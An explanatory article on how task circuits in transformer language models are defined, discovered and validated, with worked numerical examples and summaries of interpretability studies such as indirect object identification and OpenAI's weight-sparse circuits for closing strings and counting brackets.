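# Task circuits in large language models: how a pathway from the input to the next-token probability is formed, found and checked

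## How a transformer turns a prompt into a next-token probability

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A task circuit is the part of the network that carries out one kind of prediction, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Researchers study task circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. This is difficult because nobody writes the computation directly. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe that developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

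Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. This section covers decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next.

### From text to the residual stream

A good next word for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", but "is" would be an easy mistake because the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Each word in this prompt is one token, usually including the space before it. Some words are split into several tokens, and the split can depend on the space. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) mention in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one.

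An embedding matrix then supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every component of the model reads from and adds its output to. A component here means one attention head or one whole MLP block (both explained below). The residual stream vector has the same length at every layer, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The example prompt has five positions, so the model processes five of these vectors in parallel.

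Each layer makes two additions. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. Information that one component adds stays available until a later component subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues found hints of such subtraction in some neurons whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, which may free space in the stream.

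### Attention heads and MLP blocks

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at every position up to and including $t$, scales the results, and turns them into weights $A_{t,s}$ that are positive and sum to one. It then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix:

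$$o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V h_s .$$

The result $o_t$ goes into the stream at position $t$. In the example, the prediction has to come from the vector at "cabinet", which at the start contains no information about "keys". A head whose query at "cabinet" matches the key of the subject noun can copy the information that the subject is plural from three positions back. Elhage and colleagues report heads of roughly this sort, which copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, though not in the very small models they analysed in full.

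A head's query and key matrices determine where it reads, and its value and output matrices determine what it writes. Because these two operations are separate, a head can make wrong continuations more likely. Suppose one head in a one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it writes after attending to "keep" cannot depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of one-layer models.

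An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, whose entries are the block's neurons. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and a second matrix brings the result back to the length of the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it or supply stored facts. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the nonlinearity makes them much harder to analyse than the heads. The 2021 framework describes the lack of MLP blocks in its small models as a major weakness.

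Newer models vary these parts. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention and a gated MLP, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the MLP weights act on a given token. These models still add the outputs to the residual stream.

### The model as a graph

Researchers can draw the model as a graph because the input to a late component is a sum with one term for each earlier component. They can therefore ask how much of that input came from one particular head twenty layers before. Each connection from an earlier component's output to a later component's input is called an edge, and it can exist even if the layers in between do nothing.

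Edges run only from earlier to later layers and, within a layer, from the attention heads to the MLP block, because a component can read only what is already in the stream when it runs. An attention head can read only from its own position and earlier ones, so edges also go only to the same position or later ones. The graph therefore has no loops, and every route through it leads from the embeddings towards the output.

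The number of routes grows quickly with the number of layers. In a two-layer model with twelve heads per layer and no MLP blocks, one route goes straight from embedding to output, 24 pass through a single head and 144 pass through a head in each layer, for a total of 169. This count includes only routes through the values. First-layer heads can also change the queries and keys of second-layer heads, and so change which positions those heads attend to. Elhage and colleagues removed all the two-head value routes from one small model at once and found that its predictions changed little. They expected these routes to matter more in larger models. The direct route from embedding to output can only link the current token to the next, and it seems to help with pairs like "Barack" and "Obama".

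### Logits and softmax

After the last layer the model normalises the stream, that is, it rescales each vector to a standard size. It then multiplies by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of logits, one score per token. To predict what follows the prompt, only the logits at the last position count, here the ones above "cabinet". The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

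$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and a single head in the last layer adds 1.5 to the logit of "are". If normalisation has no effect, removing the head lowers that logit by 1.5 and leaves the other two unchanged.

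| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit without the head | Probability without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| is | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| in | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 |

Without the head, the model gives "is" a higher probability than the correct verb form, which is the typical agreement mistake. Removing the head doubles the probabilities of both "is" and "in", even though the head wrote nothing to the logit of "is". Softmax makes all the token probabilities sum to 1, so a change in one probability does not show which logit changed.

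The logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer, is easier to trace. Between "are" and "is" it falls from 1.0 to −0.5, a drop equal to the 1.5 that the head supplied. Between "is" and "in" it stays at 1.0, as expected. A component that adds the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the logit difference.

Probabilities also change little when they are near 0 or 1. If the logit of "are" had been 8 instead of 2, removing the same head would have lowered its probability only from 0.999 to 0.994, and a researcher looking only at probabilities might have concluded that the head had no effect. The logit difference would still have fallen by 1.5. However, the logit difference doesn't reflect changes in the logits of other tokens. If some component raised "in" to a logit of 5, the difference between "are" and "is" would remain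 1.0 while the probability of "are" dropped to about 0.05. Researchers therefore commonly measure both.

### What each component adds to a logit

Since the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are very nearly a sum too. Let $e$ be the embedding at the last position, $a_{\ell,i}$ the output there of head $i$ in layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP block, and $u_y$ the unembedding row for token $y$. Then, apart from constant terms,

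$$z_y = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(u_y \cdot e + \sum_{\ell,i} u_y \cdot a_{\ell,i} + \sum_{\ell} u_y \cdot m_\ell\Big).$$

Each term, divided by $\sigma$, is the direct contribution of one component to the logit of $y$. Researchers call this breakdown direct logit attribution. Subtracting one token's formula from another's gives the same breakdown for a logit difference.

The difficulty comes from $\sigma$, the factor by which the last normalisation divides. Elhage and colleagues show that the other steps of normalisation are fixed linear operations that can be folded into $u_y$, but $\sigma$ depends on the size of the whole stream and hence on every component. Suppose the stream has two numbers, one head writes (3, 0), everything else writes (0, 4), and normalisation divides by the vector's length. The result is (0.6, 0.8). Without the head it is (0, 1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to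 1 even though the head wrote nothing there. A component's contribution in the original run is therefore only an estimate of the effect of removing it.

Some work, such as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), leaves normalisation out of the formula. A more careful method is to fix $\sigma$ at its value in the run under study. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does this in a worked example, where the contributions add up to 0.04 logits more than the exact margin of 4.31, which is close enough for most purposes.

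Contributions can be negative. In the model that *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) examined, layers 10 and 11 reduced the gap favouring the answer, while layers 1 to 6 contributed little in either direction. A head's contribution can also be divided by source position, because its output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) used this to measure how much each group of prompt tokens adds to a logit through a given head. The logit lens, a related technique, applies the unembedding to the whole stream at an intermediate layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the lens identifies the layer at which an answer becomes visible, while direct attribution identifies the component that wrote it to the stream.

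Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested such scores on answers that a model had to infer from a sentence buried in a long text. They ranked attention heads by their direct contribution to the answer. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero. The best earlier method checked whether a head attended to the same token that the model produced, and disabling the 50 heads it picked left the score at 0.292. On the whole, a head's direct contribution seems to be a better guide than its attention, but in Gemma-3-27B, disabling the heads ranked highest by attention weights alone did more damage.

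They also ranked heads by intervening on activations, and the top ten shared only two heads with the direct-contribution ranking in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. The formula measures only the last edge of a route, from a component directly to the output, so a head that matters because a later head or MLP block uses its output can have a direct contribution near zero.

### How training sets the weights

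All the matrices above start out random, and training adjusts them. At each position in a training text, the model computes its probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The gradient of this loss is the list of its rates of change. For each logit, the gradient is the token's probability, minus one if that token is correct. If "are" is correct in the example, the values are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. The training algorithm uses the chain rule to carry these values back through the graph, from the output to the embeddings, and find how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Because of the additions, part of the gradient reaches each component directly from the output. The rest arrives through later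 components, and how much arrives depends on how those components currently use what the earlier one writes.

### Where the word "circuit" came from

The term "circuit" entered the field through work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They defined a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes are neurons, or combinations of neurons, and whose edges are the weights between them. In one of their circuits, a neuron detects cars by responding when earlier neurons detect wheels at the bottom of an image patch and windows at the top. Their definition allowed edges only between adjacent layers, which suited that network.

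The following year, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to transformers, where the residual stream lets an edge skip any number of layers. They also used the word "circuit" more narrowly for each half of a single head, calling the queries and keys the "QK circuit" and the values and output the "OV circuit". The broader sense prevailed. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, with heads, MLP blocks or finer units as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A task circuit is a subgraph proposed as the part of the model that performs one task.

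Heads and layers are convenient nodes because the architecture already defines them. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that they are the natural ones, because single heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things and some representations appear to spread over more than one layer.

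## What counts as a complete pathway for one task

Researchers have to define a task before they can look for its circuit. They must specify a distribution of prompts, a measure of success, and a contrast, which is a set of similar prompts that call for a different answer.

### Prompts, measure and contrast

One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the person who gets the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference between the two names and by the probability of the right name. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one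 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. The two measures correspond to slightly different tasks, choosing between the two names and picking the right name out of the whole vocabulary.

The contrast determines what the circuit has to explain. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use subject-verb agreement as an example. Their clean prompt $x_1$ is "The book on the table" and their corrupted prompt $x_0$ is "The books on the table". For any prompt $x$ they compute

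$$M(x) = P(\text{singular verbs} \mid x) - P(\text{plural verbs} \mid x),$$

and they define the behaviour to be explained as the change between the two prompts:

$$Q = M(x_1) - M(x_0).$$

Suppose a model gives singular verbs a total probability of 0.6 and plural verbs 0.1 after the clean prompt, and singular verbs 0.2 and plural verbs 0.5 after the corrupted one. Then $M$ is 0.5 for the clean prompt and −0.3 for the corrupted one, so $Q$ is 0.8. The circuit for this task is the part of the model that turns the change from "books" to "book" into that difference of 0.8.

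A different contrast leads to a different circuit, even if the original prompt stays the same. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which should continue with "Rome".

| Prompts compared | What differs | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" | The landmark | How the model handles the landmark and recalls its location |
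| "The Colosseum is in" and "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language | Where the model stores the language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" | The attribute requested | How the model selects which fact to recall |

Comparing two prompts can't reveal components that work the same way on both. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" would miss any component that only signals that the answer is a country.

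*CircuitSteer* (2026) measured how much the contrast matters in Gemma-2-2B by keeping the target prompts fixed and changing only the prompts compared with them. For a task about toxic text, switching from the original contrast to unrelated web text gave a circuit with an overlap of only 0.07 with the first one, calculated as the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number found in either. For sycophancy, tested with multiple-choice questions, the search failed completely when the contrast text didn't have the multiple-choice format. The effect was smaller in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences, where *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four kinds of contrast and found that they changed the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

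People choose all three parts of the definition. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that a task such as addition is a human concept that becomes concrete only through a dataset. The model may not process all the prompts in that dataset in the same way.

### How a circuit differs from a component, a direction and a trace

A single component can look like the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". If the model is then run on two random words, but with this neuron set to the activation it had on "Nobel Peace", it predicts "Prize" again. The neuron is still only part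 of the pathway, because its activation on "Nobel Peace" depended on the head and on both embeddings. The circuit consists of the edges from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, from "Peace" to the neuron, and from the neuron to the logits.

A direction in the residual stream is also less than a circuit. One direction might encode that the subject is plural, but a circuit must include the components that write this information and the ones that read it. The model may not even use the direction, since a trained classifier can detect a concept in activations that have no causal effect on the output, as Sharkey and colleagues explain. Very different circuits can also give similar directions. In the toxic-text test above, *CircuitSteer* used each circuit to compute a vector for changing the model's behaviour. These vectors remained fairly similar (a cosine of at least 0.60) even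 when the circuits shared hardly any edges.

A trace records which components were active on one prompt. It includes components that respond to the prompt's language or punctuation, and components whose output no later part of the model uses. It also can't show whether the same components would be active on another prompt of the same task. A circuit computed from many prompts can match the model's average performance on the task well but approximate the model poorly on individual prompts, as in work cited by Sharkey and colleagues.

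### Conditions for a complete pathway

For a proposed route through the model to be a complete pathway for a task, it has to meet these conditions:

- It starts at the embeddings of the prompt.
- It includes every transfer of relevant information between positions.
- It ends at the logits.
- It works across the task's prompts, and not just on average.
- Its description states what each stage computes.

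For "The keys to the cabinet", an explanation that began with an MLP block at "cabinet" would leave out how the information about the plural subject got there from "keys". The pathway must include the attention head that moved this information and the edges that supply the head's query and key vectors, because these vectors make it attend to "keys" rather than to "cabinet".

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect objects shows how hard these conditions are to meet. They traced its 26 attention heads backwards from the logits in several stages. Their explanation describes in detail how information moves between positions, but they didn't investigate the MLP blocks. Removing any one of these blocks did little harm, except in the first layer, but removing all the blocks after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. These later blocks therefore do something necessary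 that the explanation doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues also say they don't understand why one important group of heads attends where it does.

Another gap is that the circuit can explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name. This is because they isolated the circuit by replacing the output of each head outside it with the head's average output on sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. These averages remove the information about which name appears twice, but still contain the information that the next word should be a name.

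### Sufficiency, use and uniqueness

Papers often use the phrase "the circuit for" a task. This can mean that some subgraph is sufficient for the task, that the model uses this subgraph to perform the task, or that the task has only one circuit, which serves no other task. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence.

To test sufficiency, researchers keep the subgraph, replace the activations of everything else, and check whether the model still performs the task. A subgraph can pass this test without being a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by searching for one circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding, a task in which the model must recall which object is in which box. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit.

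| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed dataset did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. About 98% of its edges also appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of both. A circuit can therefore score high on the sufficiency test even when a dataset that appears to contain one task actually contains two.

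Sufficiency also doesn't establish which parts the model uses. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who finds one of them has a sufficient subgraph but has missed half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues also found that when they disabled the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A subgraph containing these backup heads instead of the usual ones might well pass a sufficiency test, even though most of what the backups do there is not part of normal operation. To show that the model uses a circuit, researchers need to intervene on it while the rest of the model runs normally, and to check for backups by disabling several parts together.

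Showing that a circuit is unique is much harder, because researchers must rule out every other circuit for the task and every other task the circuit might perform. There is already reason to doubt uniqueness. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates for one task activate different circuits, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that researchers who treat the circuit they found as the only one may overlook others that are equally valid.

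### Some hard cases

Suppose every prompt in an agreement dataset has a plural subject. A head that adds 2 to the logit of "are" on every prompt would then appear to perform the task perfectly, even though it does nothing to find the subject. Comparing plural prompts with singular ones reveals the problem. If $M$ is the logit difference between "are" and "is", the head contributes 2 to $M$ on both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", so it contributes zero to $Q$. The head may still affect the model's predictions, for instance by adjusting for how common each word is, but it isn't part of a circuit for agreement.

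Measurements that do use a contrast can have a related problem. On a corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any intervention that damages the model in a general way will tend to even out the logits, which looks like progress towards the right answer. If the wrong answer leads by 3 and the damage reduces the lead to 1, the logit difference improves by 2, even though the intervention added no information about the right answer. They recommend checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

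A harder case is a shortcut that gives the right answer on most prompts. The simplest shortcut uses only the last token, as when a model continues "Francis" with "Bacon". In an agreement dataset, the noun just before the verb might have the same number as the subject in 90 of 100 prompts. A direct route from that noun's embedding to the logits would then get those 90 right without moving any information between positions. However, it would fail on the ten prompts that distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun, so it doesn't work across the task.

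Comparing "The key to the cabinet" with "The keys to the cabinet" removes this shortcut, since the last token is the same in both. This helps find the circuit that tracks the subject, but the circuit will be missing something the model may rely on in ordinary text. That omission would be a mistake in an account of how the model usually chooses verbs, but may not be for other questions.

The last case is an MLP block that acts as a lookup table. Suppose a model answers "10 + 50 =" by moving both numbers to the final position, where one neuron responds only to the pair 10 and 50 and raises the logit of "60". Other neurons do the same for other pairs. This seems to qualify as a complete pathway, because an unbroken route runs from the embeddings to the logits and the last stage has a definite function. But a full description of that function is as long as the table itself, because it has to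 list which neurons respond to which pairs, not just say that the block "looks up the answer". It would also be wrong to say that the model carries out an addition algorithm, since the table has no answer for a pair it doesn't contain.

### Do pathways run from simple to complex?

People sometimes describe language models as moving from low-level processing in the early layers to high-level processing in the later ones. Every pathway runs from low to high in the sense that its edges only go from earlier to later parts of the model. Two studies address the more interesting claim that simple operations happen in lower layers and complex ones in higher layers.

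In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied two-step tasks. In one, the model has to find the opposite of a word and then capitalise it, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". They tested four models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on 15 such tasks. Each prompt contained five examples with the final answers but not the intermediate ones, so the model had to infer both steps.

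In their first experiment, they blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, then repeated this from deeper and deeper layers. When the block started at the first layer, the model couldn't infer the task. When it started somewhat deeper, the model often gave the answer to just one of the steps, such as "slow". When it started deeper still, the model gave the full answer. This suggests that models extract the rules for the two steps from the examples at different depths.

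The second experiment tested whether a model's internal representation of the whole task would help with each step separately. They averaged the residual stream at the last position over 100 two-step prompts. They then inserted this average into prompts that asked for only one of the steps and contained no examples. For each step they calculated

$$\text{strength} = \frac{A_{\text{inserted}} - A_0}{A_5 - A_0},$$

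where $A_0$ is the accuracy without examples, $A_5$ is the accuracy with five examples, and $A_{\text{inserted}}$ is the best accuracy after inserting the average at any one layer. A strength of 1 means that the inserted vector helped as much as the examples.

The average strength in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.66 across only six of the tasks, and about 0.60 across all 15 in the full results. In five of the 15, one step had a strength above 0.9 and the other below 0.1, so a good average can come from a vector that transfers only one of the steps.

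Some of the high scores may not reflect separate representations of the two steps. Six of the tasks begin by selecting an item from a list, and in all six the second step had a strength of at least 0.94. The prompts used to test that step contained a single item, which is also the last item, so a vector that represented the whole task "take the last item and capitalise it" would capitalise it too. Capitalising had a strength of 0.99 in this task but only 0.24 when the first step was to find an antonym, so it seems unlikely that the model has one reusable representation of capitalising that works in both tasks. The score also doesn't show that the two steps occur at different depths, because it takes the best layer for each step.

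To find out when the model carries out the steps, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer. The intermediate answer was strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it in later layers. They also masked the constraints in 69 instructions that were more realistic, and found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked up the required output format mostly between layers 17 and 20, and requirements about tone and content more gradually.

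This is reasonable evidence that models often process two dependent steps in order. It doesn't show that simpler steps come first. Capitalising a word is surely simpler than finding its antonym, but it comes second because the model has to find the antonym before it can capitalise it. The study shows roughly when each step happens, but it doesn't identify the heads or MLP blocks that carry out each step, so it doesn't describe a circuit. Yang and colleagues add that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, and that their masking method might separate similar steps less well.

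*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) claims that simpler skills occupy shallower layers, which it calls "stratification", and that complex skills build on simpler ones, which it calls "inclusiveness". It studies three skills in GPT-2 small: using information from the previous token, induction (finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting what followed it), and in-context learning, which here means following the pattern of examples in the prompt. An earlier version of the work, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), says that its method finds the complete paths of a skill.

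The method first splits each layer into 29 terms that add up exactly to the layer's output. The MLP block makes this difficult because its output for a sum of inputs differs from the total of its outputs for each input separately. For example, a neuron that sets negative values to zero outputs 1 for the sum of 2 and −1, but its separate outputs for 2 and −1 add up to 2. To correct such differences, Chen and colleagues include an extra term, which would be −1 here.

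They then remove unimportant edges to get a circuit for a sample of text, and do the same for two altered versions of the sample. One version lacks the skill, and the other keeps only the last token, to catch shortcuts like predicting "Bacon" from "Francis" alone. A path belongs to the skill if, in a large enough share of the samples, it appears in the circuit for the original text but not in the other two.

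The important paths for the previous-token skill ended mostly in layers 1 and 2, those for induction mostly in layers 2 to 6, and those for in-context learning throughout the model. This mostly fits stratification. However, the paths for the two simpler skills also had important endpoints in layer 11, the last layer, and the chart comparing the skills shows only layers 1 to 10. The pattern was also clearer with three of the five edge-removal methods tested than with the other two. The order of complexity comes from earlier research and was not measured in this study.

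Their main evidence for inclusiveness is that 74% of the edges in the induction paths also appear in the previous-token paths, up from 19% before they filtered out unrelated paths. If induction includes the previous-token skill, though, most of the previous-token edges should appear in the induction paths, but this percentage measures the reverse. They also report that 81% of the edges for one in-context learning task appear in the previous-token paths, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two skills occupy different depths.

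When Chen and colleagues removed a skill's paths, the model gave its original answer on at most 8% of the samples, compared with 18% to 30% after they removed 500 random paths. So the paths they found seem important. But removing the paths for any one skill also ruined the results for all the other skills. Shared parts or general damage to the model could explain this, so the test doesn't tie a set of paths to one skill.

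These paths are not complete by the conditions above. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a skill's paths cannot reproduce the model's output, because they leave out the effects of the background text and of the last token. The filter can also discard steps that the skill needs. For example, it removes a path that is essential to induction if that path is also active on text without induction.

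## Two pathways followed from the first layer to the output

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A language model that continues `print("hello` must therefore carry the type of mark from the opening position to the last one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a circuit for this task with only 12 nodes and 9 edges, and their diagram shows all of them. This circuit is closer to a complete pathway than those described so far, but the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, had to train a special kind of model to get it.

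### A model with most of its weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the vector. Explaining why a neuron is active therefore requires adding up hundreds or thousands of small terms. Gao and colleagues wanted models in which that sum has only a few terms.

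They trained transformers of roughly the GPT-2 design on Python code that larger models had generated. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations nonzero wherever a component reads or writes. Other methods can make the interactions between units sparse too, but as *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, zero weights guarantee that no stray connections remain.

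Each model kept one dense part, a table that adds a score to every logit based only on the current token. The table stores common pairs of tokens so that the sparse weights don't have to.

### How pruning isolates a circuit

A node in these circuits is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or a point where a component reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. These units are much smaller than whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

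Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to end a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. In another, it has to continue a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string. For each task they then looked for the smallest group of nodes that could do it. They gave every node $i$ a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes, and replaced its activation $x_i$ with

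$$m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i ,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. This is mean ablation. An optimiser sets the switches to make the loss on the task and the number of remaining nodes both small. Since a switch has no gradient, the optimiser uses the gradient of a smooth curve in its place. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer ($e^{-0.15}$). The switches are the same for every prompt and every position, so the method can't pick different nodes for different prompts.

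The choice of ablation affects what the search finds. The prompts come in pairs, and in one version of the set-or-string task both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. If the researchers had replaced activations with their values on the other prompt of the pair, the replacements would have preserved the name, and the circuit would have lacked the part that copies it. An average over general Python code does not supply the name, so the circuit has to include that part. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that swapping activations between paired prompts gave better scores but unsatisfying circuits.

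After pruning, they also rescale and shift the logits, because the pruned models' probabilities are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

### Closing a string

The string-closing pathway has two stages. The model's vocabulary treats an opening bracket and quotation mark as one token, either `("` or `('`.

At this token's position, two neurons in the MLP block of layer 0, the first layer, read the embedding. One is positive for both `("` and `('`, so it signals that a string opens here. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so its sign gives the type of quote mark. Gao and colleagues call them the "quote detector" and the "quote type classifier". Each writes to its own channel of the stream, where an attention head in layer 10 reads it.

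This head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last position is about the same positive number on every prompt, so the head attends to the token with a large key, the opening mark. It then copies the type to the last position, where a positive value favours the double closing mark and a negative value favours the single one.

Some invented numbers show what the key contributes. Suppose the product of query and key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. The weight on the opening mark is then

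$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 20} \approx 0.99,$$

and the head writes about +0.99 or −0.99. With 200 other tokens it would still write 0.94. If the head had no key and simply averaged over all positions, the sign would still be right, but the output would be 0.05 after 20 other tokens and 0.005 after 200. The detector therefore keeps the signal strong in long strings.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* lists the parts as five residual channels, two MLP neurons, and one query-key channel and one value channel in the attention head. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. The other 32 may matter for other text, so the diagram shows only what these parts do on this task.

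Gao and colleagues checked the circuit on text beyond the task's own prompts. When they fixed the query at a constant value across all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so the query is nearly constant in general. Even on ordinary code, the channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. However, they chose this channel as a good example, and some of the circuit's other nodes respond to more than one thing.

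The pathway meets the conditions from the previous section. It runs from the embeddings to the logits, includes the one transfer between positions, and has a stated function at each stage. Gao and colleagues say they are confident that the model closes strings this way on their task.

### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicts

Deciding between `]` and `]]` takes an extra stage, because the model has to count. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up into an "open bracket detector". The head's query is almost zero, so the head attends equally to all tokens and averages the detector over the text so far. This average roughly measures how deeply the list is nested.

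This average varies continuously, but the model's output depends on a yes-or-no distinction. A head in layer 4 uses the average as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant that takes a share of the attention and writes nothing. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head has almost no effect. When the average is high, attention moves to the real tokens, and the head raises the logit of `]]`.

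An average is a poor way to count brackets, because it also depends on the length of the text. The table uses invented numbers and assumes the model predicts `]]` when the average is above 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
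| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues observed both kinds of mistake in the full, unpruned model. On long nested lists, the model wrongly predicted a single bracket, and its errors closely tracked the size of the averaged signal. A code comment with unmatched brackets made it close a flat list with two brackets. These mistakes are stronger evidence for the circuit than a good score on the task's own prompts, because the researchers had built the circuit from prompts without these features.

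Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. They may average over the text too, but other ways of counting could also become less accurate with length, so these mistakes don't show that the models use the same circuit.

The description of the bracket circuit is less complete than that of the string circuit. Gao and colleagues removed some parts by hand because they seemed redundant, including 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, and strengthened others to compensate. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the account.

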